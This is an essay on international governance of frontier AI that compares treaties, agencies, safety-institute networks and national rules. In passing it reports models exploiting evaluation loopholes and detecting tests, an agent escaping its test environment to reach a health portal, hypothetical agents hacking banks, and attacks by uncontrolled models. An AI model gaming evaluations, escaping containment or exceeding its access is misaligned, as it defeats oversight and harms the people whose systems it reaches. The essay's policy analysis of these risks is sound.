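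On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, António Guterres, the outgoing UN secretary-general, asked states to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that cannot carry these out alone (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

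Guterres did not ask for a treaty, though his "framework" is easily confused with Singapore's "framework convention". According to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, he wants compatible national approaches, and the hosts' final declaration is a political appeal without firm funding. The newspaper found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Except for the independent oversight, his framework is closer to interoperability than to a treaty. He has not said who would carry out the oversight or what would happen to a country that refused, and he leaves office at the end of December.

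### The convention that already exists

One binding AI treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, has been open for signature since September 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drafted it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States and Japan. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, but the convention enters into force only about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It still lacked those ratifications at the end of 2025.

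Each party must make sure that AI activities covered by the treaty respect human rights, democratic institutions and the rule of law. It must have measures to identify and reduce risks, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or ban. People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest decisions made with it, and must have somewhere to complain. Each party also needs its own independent oversight body and must report its progress to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. If C joined, the woman refused a loan could point to these duties, though she would still depend on C's law to apply them to the bank.

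The negotiators disagreed most over how to treat private companies. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a party must "address" the risks in keeping with the treaty's purpose, either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly or by taking other appropriate measures, and it must declare which it has chosen. One party could therefore impose the full set of duties on its AI laboratories while another relied on existing consumer law and voluntary guidance, and both would comply. This flexibility made it easier for the United States to sign, but it weakens the treaty for frontier AI, since private companies build nearly all the leading models.

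The convention also excludes national defence entirely, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. Research on systems not yet in use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply if an agent escaped from a test and read medical records. But it provides no inspectorate to investigate such a case and no penalty for a state that ignored it, and the parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. The convention gives the parties common duties but does little to create the confidence that the two countries in the example needed.

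### Four jobs for an agency

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) first considered what work an international body would need to do, and then what form it should take. They described four models, each built around a different job. The table compares each model with its closest equivalent, either existing or proposed by governments.

| Model | Job | Precedent | Nearest counterpart in late 2026 |
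|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert consensus on capabilities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |
| Advanced AI Governance Organisation | Set standards, help states apply them, perhaps monitor compliance | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), IAEA | The institution that the Call's signatories want to explore |
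| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire advanced AI and spread access to it | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Shared regional pools of processors, suggested at Bridgetown |
| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the models and computing power for safety work | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Joint work by public AI safety institutes, on a smaller scale |

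The commission is the easiest to create, because states only have to listen to it, and the UN already has one. Its Scientific Panel has 40 members and two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The IPCC takes years to produce each assessment, and governments approve its summaries line by line. The Scientific Panel also publishes shorter thematic briefs, and released one on the loss of human control on the day the Call appeared (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). These briefs are quicker to produce, but governments can more easily disown findings they have not approved.

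Combining these jobs in one agency would create conflicts between them. A collaborative that spreads powerful models to many countries may also spread the means of misuse, which a governance organisation exists to contain. A safety project needs access to companies' most sensitive models, and companies may refuse if the same agency can penalise them for what its researchers find. Yet poorer states are more likely to accept inspection from a body that also provides them with benefits. The IAEA has combined such roles since 1957, promoting civilian nuclear technology while checking that nobody diverts it to weapons.

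### Nuclear inspectors and air safety auditors

OpenAI's leaders have proposed an authority like the IAEA that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The IAEA is an attractive model because its inspectors enter the facilities of sovereign states and measure the nuclear material there.

Regroup Playbook objects that the IAEA polices scarce physical material and state-run plants, whereas anyone can copy software. Supporters answer that the largest training runs need data centres full of specialised chips, which are physical and hard to hide. Whether that is enough is a technical question about verification. A political difference is just as serious. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the states that gave up nuclear weapons must accept full inspections, while the five recognised weapon states only volunteer some civilian sites for inspection. An AI agency would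 have to start with the United States and China, two of the states exempt from that requirement. The IAEA's board can refer violations to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006, but both countries hold a veto there.

Regroup Playbook prefers ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, as the model for an AI agency. More than fifty nations met in Chicago in 1944 and agreed on weather reports, air traffic control and pilot licences, but they disagreed on routes and fares and left those largely to bilateral deals. ICAO now maintains standards in 19 technical annexes, and national regulators apply them. An equivalent for AI would set common safety rules and leave export controls and access to computing power to smaller groups. Aviation's reporting culture is also worth copying, because pilots and airlines report near misses without fear that regulators will punish honest mistakes.

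The comparison has two weaknesses. An aircraft has to land, so the receiving country can refuse it, but a model can serve customers in C from a server anywhere, or as a file they have already downloaded. AI also lacks the settled tests that aviation and toxicology rely on. The reporting rule's protection from blame encourages a laboratory to disclose an escaped agent early, but it also removes some of the consequences that Bovens thought essential to accountability. Aviation handles this by still punishing gross negligence and wilful misconduct. An AI treaty would need to specify which conduct loses protection and whether the owner of the invaded computer can still sue.

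### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify jurisdictions. The idea follows ICAO, which audits national regulators rather than airlines. The organisation's auditors would check whether a state's rules for civilian AI meet agreed minimum standards and whether its regulator enforces them. National regulators would still supervise individual companies, so international officials would not see most company files, which makes the plan easier for governments to accept. The plan excludes military AI.

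Member states would penalise an uncertified jurisdiction through trade. They would pass laws against importing goods that contain AI from that jurisdiction or whose supply chain depends on such AI. They could also refuse to export specialised chips to it.

Suppose that country A fails its audit because its regulator cannot compel a laboratory to hand over test results. Country C, a member, then bars its bank from buying A's credit model. A carmaker in a third country that uses A's software to steer its cars can no longer sell them in C. A's laboratory earns $10 billion a year, 40% of it in member states, and meeting the standard would cost it $1 billion. Because it stands to lose $4 billion in sales, it presses its government to give the regulator that power. If member states supplied only 5% of its revenue, it would lose $500 million and would rather accept that loss than meet the standard.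 In this example, the threat of lost sales works once member states supply more than a tenth of the laboratory's revenue.

Similar sanctions have worked. The American aviation authority rates other countries' regulators against ICAO standards, and in May 2021 it downgraded Mexico's. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the top rating in September 2023. A World Trade Organization dispute over shrimp gives some legal support for such sanctions. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles during fishing. WTO judges held in 1998 that such a ban could be justified in principle but that the United States had applied it unfairly, and in 2001 they accepted a revised version.

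The Mexican case worked because Mexico's airlines could not replace the United States market. With frontier AI, the country imposing the ban may be the dependent one. If the uncertified country makes the best models, its customers in C lose a tool that their foreign competitors keep, and C's government will hesitate to enforce the ban. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods depended on which model. Emmanuel Macron has nevertheless moved towards the idea, arguing in a message to the Bridgetown summit that access to markets should be conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

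### An agreement to stop

All these designs assume that companies may keep building more capable models if they are careful. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to kill everyone, rejects that assumption. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), would stop the growth of AI capabilities until development could proceed safely.

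The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and would put runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under supervision. Parties would move all but small clusters of advanced chips into monitored facilities and outlaw research that brings superintelligence closer or helps anyone evade the checks. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the system and could act against a state that built a banned model, by force if necessary.

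The draft shows how much a treaty has to contain to prevent even one dangerous model. Limits on chips in data centres are not enough, because better methods let developers train a stronger model with less computing power, so the draft also restricts what scientists may study and publish. Its drafters acknowledge that advances in technique could undermine the treaty and that the political will for it is missing. Readers who share their estimate of the danger may still find the restrictions reasonable, but for others the draft is a good argument for a narrower agreement.

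### All states, or those that can build it

Treaty supporters disagree most about who should negotiate. Some want a universal process through the UN, and others want a small group of states that host frontier developers or control their supplies.

The UN already has the beginnings of a universal process. After leaders agreed the Global Digital Compact in 2024, the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel to provide evidence and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss it. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI. The Dialogue is meant to give governments a place to align their rules, but it has no power to make rules itself.

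Developing states have practical reasons for wanting this venue. Their citizens use models that others tested, often in other languages. The Scientific Panel reports that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Poorer countries also have less capacity to respond to incidents. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, counts about 500 incident-response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the Bridgetown summit that a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also wants models to be sold only on the condition that buyers can cut them off in an emergency. A club of AI powers would have little reason to put either demand on its agenda.

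China also favours a universal forum. In 2024 it introduced a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, with more than 140 states as co-sponsors. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely seat, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The plan offers developing states technology, training and a voice, and gives China a leading role in a body it would host. It emphasises sharing AI over inspecting it, so it would do less to reassure governments that fear what Chinese laboratories might build. A separate organisation could also draw attention away from the UN's own Dialogue.

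A club's advantages are speed and relevance. Guterres himself says that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. An agreement between those two countries would cover most of the danger, and a hundred more signatures would add little. Talks among many states can also drag on, since consensus allows each of them to delay. In November governments extended the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which had already lasted years, to 2028. A small group can also share sensitive test results that nobody would give to the whole UN membership. But a club of friendly states, though easier to form than a club of the most capable ones, would leave out either Washington or Beijing and so address only half the problem.

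Many governments belong to both camps. Norway wrote the Call with Finland and has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals (Norwegian government, *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). A single treaty could also set different duties for different states, requiring incident reports from all of them but inspections only in those that host frontier training. This would match the duties to the danger, but the few inspected states would have to accept a burden that the others don't share.

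The Montreal Protocol shows how a club can grow into a universal agreement. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in 1987, and it barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay to comply, and every UN member eventually ratified it. Guterres has proposed a fund for AI capacity too, with a target of about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the Bridgetown declaration names no donors.

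## The case for a network of public institutes and joint research

A treaty depends on facts that all its parties accept. The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian Call want states to convene when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds, but somebody would have to measure those capabilities in a way that satisfies governments that distrust each other. Supporters of a network of public institutes want to build the ability to do this now, so that the tests are ready if governments later agree on a treaty, or simply on accepting each other's certificates. Like the supporters of technical standards, they expect scientists to agree on methods before legislatures agree on law.

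The nuclear test ban is the best precedent. In 1976 diplomats in Geneva were far from agreeing to end all nuclear tests, but they set up a group of seismologists from both sides of the Cold War to work out how to detect underground explosions. Over the next two decades the group ran three large exercises in which stations around the world exchanged data. When states agreed a comprehensive ban in 1996, they based much of its monitoring system on this work. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it, but its stations detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

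AI testers have a harder job than seismologists who detect bomb tests, because an AI model can behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Joint research could shorten the wait for evidence, though it would not remove the dilemma. Many officials already agree on the problem, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Experts in many countries accept that today's evaluations fall short, even though the EU, China and the United States govern AI differently.

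### From Bletchley to Seoul

Around the Bletchley summit of November 2023, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. Other governments followed. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to co-operate on the science of AI safety, and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes.

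The founding members differed slightly from the signatories. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul, but that Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, named Kenya as the final member instead. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India do not belong, although both have set up their own AI safety bodies.

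The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. They chose four areas of work: safety research, good practice in testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of more countries. They also agreed that a risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, according to a 2024 fact sheet on the launch from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute.

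Since then, several bodies have dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its co-ordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name probably also made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), American officials said their aims in the Network were to promote innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian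 influence. If the Network adopted those aims, it would struggle to admit China.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and issued their first guidance on good practice. They choose topics, run joint tests and publish methods by agreement. The Network cannot make a company hand over a model, require a member to adopt a method, decide whether a model is safe enough to release, or hear complaints from individuals, such as the woman in country C with her loan.

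### Unequal members

The members differ greatly in what their governments ask of them and what they can spend.

| Member | Body | Role | Official funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Tests and researches advanced AI to inform government | £60m a year until 2029/30, plus £120m announced in October 2026 |
| United States | CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI | Evaluates models; writes guidelines and helps industry with voluntary standards | $10m in fiscal 2026 |
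| European Union | AI Office | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Research, partly through independent institutes | C$50m over five years |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Tests AI and advises regulators | A$29.9m to set it up |
| France | INESIA | Joins up existing state laboratories and agencies | Through those bodies |

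The British figures come from the spending plans of DSIT, the science and technology department, which gave the institute £66 million in 2025/26. The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) that the extra £120 million was part of a package that also pays for a laboratory to detect biological threats. DSIT says in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute has over 100 technical staff, has tested more than 30 advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers.

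The United States has most of the frontier developers but a much smaller institute than Britain. Its centre, CAISI, gets $10 million of the $1.85 billion that Congress gave NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more. *Budget updates and discussion* (2026) sets out NIST's plan to raise spending on the centre from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. A House bill would authorise $20 million a year, though FedScoop reported that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told NIST the real need is closer to $100 million. Britain, which has far fewer frontier developers, is about to spend roughly that much.

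The US centre may have a worse problem than money. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) describes an agency with no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April, and his successor resigned within months. Over the summer the centre stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed, and members of Congress asked why. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will soften findings to please the industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more money. The loss of the reports is the most serious problem for the Network, because members can build a shared set of facts only if each publishes its own findings, and the American centre is closest to the companies.

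The institutes also get access to models in different ways. The British and American bodies depend on voluntary agreements with companies, while the AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model under the AI Act in order to evaluate it. Britain has no such right, although it has the strongest known testing staff and a longer record of testing than the EU.

### What the July 2026 guidance recommends

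NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance for outside evaluators who test models for governments and businesses. It covers only automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, marks the answers. The Network's members built on draft guidance from NIST and added detail, especially on how to draw out a model's capabilities.

An institute that wants to know whether a model can answer graduate-level chemistry questions should first write down exactly what it means to measure and which claims the result could support. It should then look for an existing set of questions and check that they are hard enough to distinguish the leading models and not so widely available that they may be in the model's training data.

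Institutes that compare results should always mark answers by the same criteria, or differences in marking could be mistaken for differences between models. They should also use the same prompt if they want to know whether it works better on one model than on another. But to find the best each model can do, they may have to adapt the prompt, because one that suits one model may confuse another.

An evaluator who keeps adjusting prompts on the same questions will end up with an inflated score. The Network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three sets. With 200 chemistry questions, an institute might use 5 to get a feel for the model, 150 to refine its prompts and settings, and the remaining 45 only once, to produce the score it reports. The Network calls failing to keep these sets separate one of the most common and serious mistakes in this work.

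The remaining advice is about making results reliable and repeatable. Evaluators should run each question several times, report the margin of uncertainty, and check a sample of the automated marks against human judgement. They should keep full logs and record the model's version, settings, and provider, because the same model can have materially different abilities when run by different providers. They should read transcripts to see whether the model cheated, for example by finding the answers online, and report any sign that it detected that it was being tested, though a model may do so without mentioning it.

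Most of this is ordinary scientific practice, but it would help a supervisor in C who receives a test report from A to know what to look for and ask for whatever was missing. The guidance does not cover how bad a score must be to cause concern, because the members left the interpretation of results out of its scope, though in 2024 they had named common interpretation as a priority. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance also leaves out the design of new tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of agents. The Network expects many of its recommendations to apply to agents too, but the members have yet to jointly address the problems raised by an agent that leaves its test environment, like the one that reached Australia's Medicare portal.

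In February 2026 the network's members listed eight points of consensus and five open questions in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The questions included how to test a whole system instead of the model inside it, and how much evaluators should disclose. By July individual members had published papers on some of them. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and France's about what to test first when time and money are short. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute urged evaluators to explain their purpose and methods fully, but would let them withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, or that would spoil a test if they leaked. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the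 next round of guidance will focus on agents.

### Britain and Canada

Some of the closest cooperation is between pairs of governments. The British and American institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI safety science.

The renewed agreement has three parts (The St Kitts Nevis Observer, 2026). The two governments will work on security standards compatible enough for each to recognise the other's. They will share more information, sending sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their experts will meet regularly to compare what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them. The agreement commits the two governments only to "explore" staff exchanges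 and co-ordinated evaluations.

The main advantage of bilateral cooperation over the Network is access to intelligence channels. If an institute finds that a model can help attack a power grid, it can hardly share the details with ten governments that have different secrecy rules, but two allies that already exchange intelligence can discuss them the same week. However, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya and the EU are outside the Five Eyes, so sharing more of the important findings this way will leave the Network with fewer of them.

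### Common evidence and common funds

Researchers have been more inclusive than the institutes. The *International AI Safety Report* draws on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among those that nominated someone to the 2026 edition's advisory panel. The British institute and Mila, a research centre in Montreal, provide the secretariat. Governments nominate advisers but do not approve the text, and the writers make no policy recommendations. This protects the science from diplomatic pressure, but it also means that no government has to accept the findings.

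The *International AI Safety Report* describes what researchers know, and the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists what they should find out next. Over 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from American and Chinese universities and from the leading American companies, discussed the *Consensus* in Singapore in April 2025, and it appeared that May. It divides the work into three parts. Assessment means measuring how dangerous a system is and how likely it is to cause harm. Development means specifying what a system should do, training it to do that, and checking that the training worked. Control means monitoring a system in use and being able to stop or correct it, even if it resists. The participants also looked for topics on which competitors have an interest in sharing results, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.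 The *Consensus* has no budget, so its influence depends on whether funders follow it.

Joint funding has been harder to arrange. At the 2024 San Francisco meeting, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and recordings. That total includes only the first of South Korea's four annual payments of $1.8 million, according to NIST's breakdown, so the full pledges were larger. But each government planned to spend its money through its own agencies, on a common list of topics. The biggest contribution for that year, $3.8 million from the United States, was to go through USAID, the aid agency that the next administration closed in 2025.

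The topic was also a questionable first choice. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had advised the members to pick urgent subjects on which they could achieve more together than separately, such as the safety frameworks that companies had promised to write. Faked images do real harm, but many other agencies and companies were already working on them.

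The Alignment Project comes closer to a true pool. The British institute started it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its partners included the Canadian institute, philanthropic funders, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Applicants from any country could seek grants of up to £1 million through a single competition, and some could also get free computing. OpenAI and Microsoft joined by February 2026, bringing the fund to about £27 million, and the first awards went to 60 projects in eight countries. A researcher in a country with no institute can get public money for safety work this way. The fund is still less than half of the British institute's annual spending, and part of it comes from companies whose products the researchers may criticise.

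### A CERN for AI

Some researchers and politicians want to go further and put the work in one place. They usually point to CERN, which 12 European states founded in 1954 because none of them could afford a large accelerator alone. "CERN for AI" can mean either a laboratory that only studies safety, like the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described in 2023, or one that would build frontier models.

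University teams seldom have the computing power for experiments on large models, and companies have little reason to pay for safety research that mainly benefits their competitors. A joint laboratory would address both problems, and it could offer researchers from poorer countries the same equipment as those from California. It could also follow CERN's founding convention, which rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available.

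Physicists at CERN control their accelerator, but researchers at a joint AI safety laboratory would have to ask companies for their best models, and the companies could refuse or set conditions. The researchers could do much of their work on open models, which anyone can download, but they could not use these to study how the newest closed systems behave. Ho and colleagues also worried that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can influence a model before its release. Governments that want a joint laboratory would do best to secure access to the models before they secure a building.

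A laboratory that builds its own models would have access to them from the start. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. If the ban on such work elsewhere held, no company or country would need to cut corners to keep up with a rival, and the member states could share the benefits.

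The laboratory would only add one more competitor to the race unless the ban were in place, and the ban would need a treaty at least as demanding as any that governments have so far failed to negotiate. The consortium would also concentrate enormous power in one institution, where a single theft or mistake could be catastrophic. It could not follow CERN's rule of openness, since publishing a dangerous model's weights would defeat the purpose.

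European supporters of a model-building laboratory mostly aim instead to reduce dependence on American and Chinese companies. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed one in 2025 at an estimated cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years, whereas CERN spends well under €2 billion a year. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also compared her plan for very large public-private computing centres to a CERN for AI. Such a laboratory might develop safer methods and give public researchers a frontier model to examine, but governments would be paying for it mainly as industrial policy, so its directors would face the same pressure as companies to release models quickly.

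### A network without powers

Critics can fairly say that the Network only exchanges papers. In two years its members have produced joint tests, statements and one guide to a basic kind of evaluation. Australia and the United States are both members, but the Network has published no procedure requiring one member to warn another that an agent has escaped. It has no penalties, and its rules do not require the American centre to resume publishing.

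The members also share tools. The British institute gives away Inspect, a program for running evaluations, and DSIT describes it as an international reference point. When evaluators in two countries use the same program, they are more likely to notice if their results differ because of their settings rather than the model. Methods can also enter law. NAAIMES points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for companies to show that their evaluations are valid and reproducible. The Network's advice explains how an evaluator might do that.

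The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which central bank governors set up in 1974, shows that a network of national regulators can set international standards even though its decisions have no legal force. In 1988 its members agreed that banks should hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, and more than a hundred countries eventually adopted the rule. The committee needed no powers of its own because its members could require banks in their own countries to raise more capital.

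Most members of the Network cannot do anything similar. Even if the British institute's staff came back from Seoul with an excellent test, they would still need a developer's permission to run it. The weakness is therefore more in national laws than in the Network. A legal right for each institute to test the models sold or built in its country would probably do more good than a charter for the Network. It would also leave each legislature free to decide what should follow from a bad result.

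## The case for national rules first and narrow agreements

Supporters of a fourth proposal think national legislatures should write nearly all AI rules, at least for now, and watch how other countries' laws work. Only legislatures can give public institutes a right to test AI models. Governments would sign international agreements only on specific shared problems, such as warning each other of a dangerous incident. The most powerful supporter is the United States government, though its policy is not always consistent with the proposal.

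### Why let the rules differ

Nobody yet knows which AI rules work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose writers are open to a new American oversight body, concedes that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Legislators can also fail to anticipate new kinds of AI. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained no rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

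A common rule adopted too early could spread its mistakes to every country that adopts it. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the American drug regulator, held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain, because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad but in very few in the United States. If American law had required her to accept West Germany's decision, the drug would have harmed many more American babies.

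Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries each need a rule for credit models, and any untested rule has a 30% chance of working. If all ten adopt the same rule, there is a 70% chance that it fails everywhere. If they try ten different rules, the chance that at least one works is about 97% (1 − 0.7^10), and the other countries can copy it. Before anyone copies, an average of three countries have a working rule under either approach, so the whole gain from trying different rules comes from learning which one worked.

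Bengio and colleagues describe the risk that acting early will entrench a bad rule. This risk is probably greater internationally than nationally, because many governments would have to agree to change an international rule.

Supporters also argue that elected governments should answer for their own laws. In Bovens's terms, voters are a forum that can punish a legislature, but they cannot vote out the staff of an international agency. This is a good objection to an agency that writes new rules on its own authority. It is weaker against a treaty with fixed duties, because elected legislatures can debate the treaty before their governments ratify it. National control also does not make governments answerable to people abroad. The woman refused a loan in country C has no vote in country A, where the developer works.

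The last argument is that a state that limits its own laboratories may fall behind a rival that does not. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying "We must stay ahead" and reports that he described American laboratories at the frontier as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. As in the two-country example in the case for a treaty, the risk of falling behind is a reason to refuse limits that a rival would secretly break, but not limits that both sides would keep.

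### What the United States rejects

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In a statement to the UN that year, the United States called efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and said that AI governance "must respect national sovereignty". In New Delhi the following February, Kratsios argued that governance should serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

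American officials have not softened this refusal, but they now talk about the dangers differently. In 2025 Kratsios dismissed worry about existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. By June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was open to working with other countries on security threats, though he remained "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", but VOA quotes him saying at a November summit in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful" with the technology. According to Frudd, he also said he and China's president, Xi Jinping, wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy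 trillions of dollars of value.

Washington, which chairs the G20 group of large economies this year, has sought the group's support for its approach. On 1 September, Stan (2026) reported in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the United States would press members not to create new oversight bodies. The next day, ministers from all the members endorsed a non-binding text, which leaders are due to consider at their December summit in Florida (Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*).

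In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers prefer to apply existing sector rules first and to write new ones only where those leave gaps. The text contains no clause telling governments to avoid new regulators, although press reports said it did. The ministers also want regulators to weigh what is lost by delaying a useful technology, and they call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies while allowing for international discussions. China and Russia agreed to this too, so the principle protects governments that do not face free elections as well as those that do.

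The technology companies at the meeting disagreed about regulation. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. Hassabis and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called for international standards and oversight, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, pointed to a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and asked for close international coordination. Those attacks had already happened, so they count as the actual harm that Huang wanted governments to regulate.

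### What it accepts from Beijing

At a Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, and to open a channel for incidents. Kratsios welcomed the dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The White House fact sheet announcing the agreement does not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other.

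Bessent went further on 10 November, when he said he expected the two governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China does not belong to the Network, so these exchanges would give the two leading AI powers some of the co-operation that the Network's members already have, without either joining an institution. He also warned that their approaches would "not always converge".

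A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). These details matter, and the United States and the Soviet Union made clear what each side had to report in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. A line can also go unanswered, as it did in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

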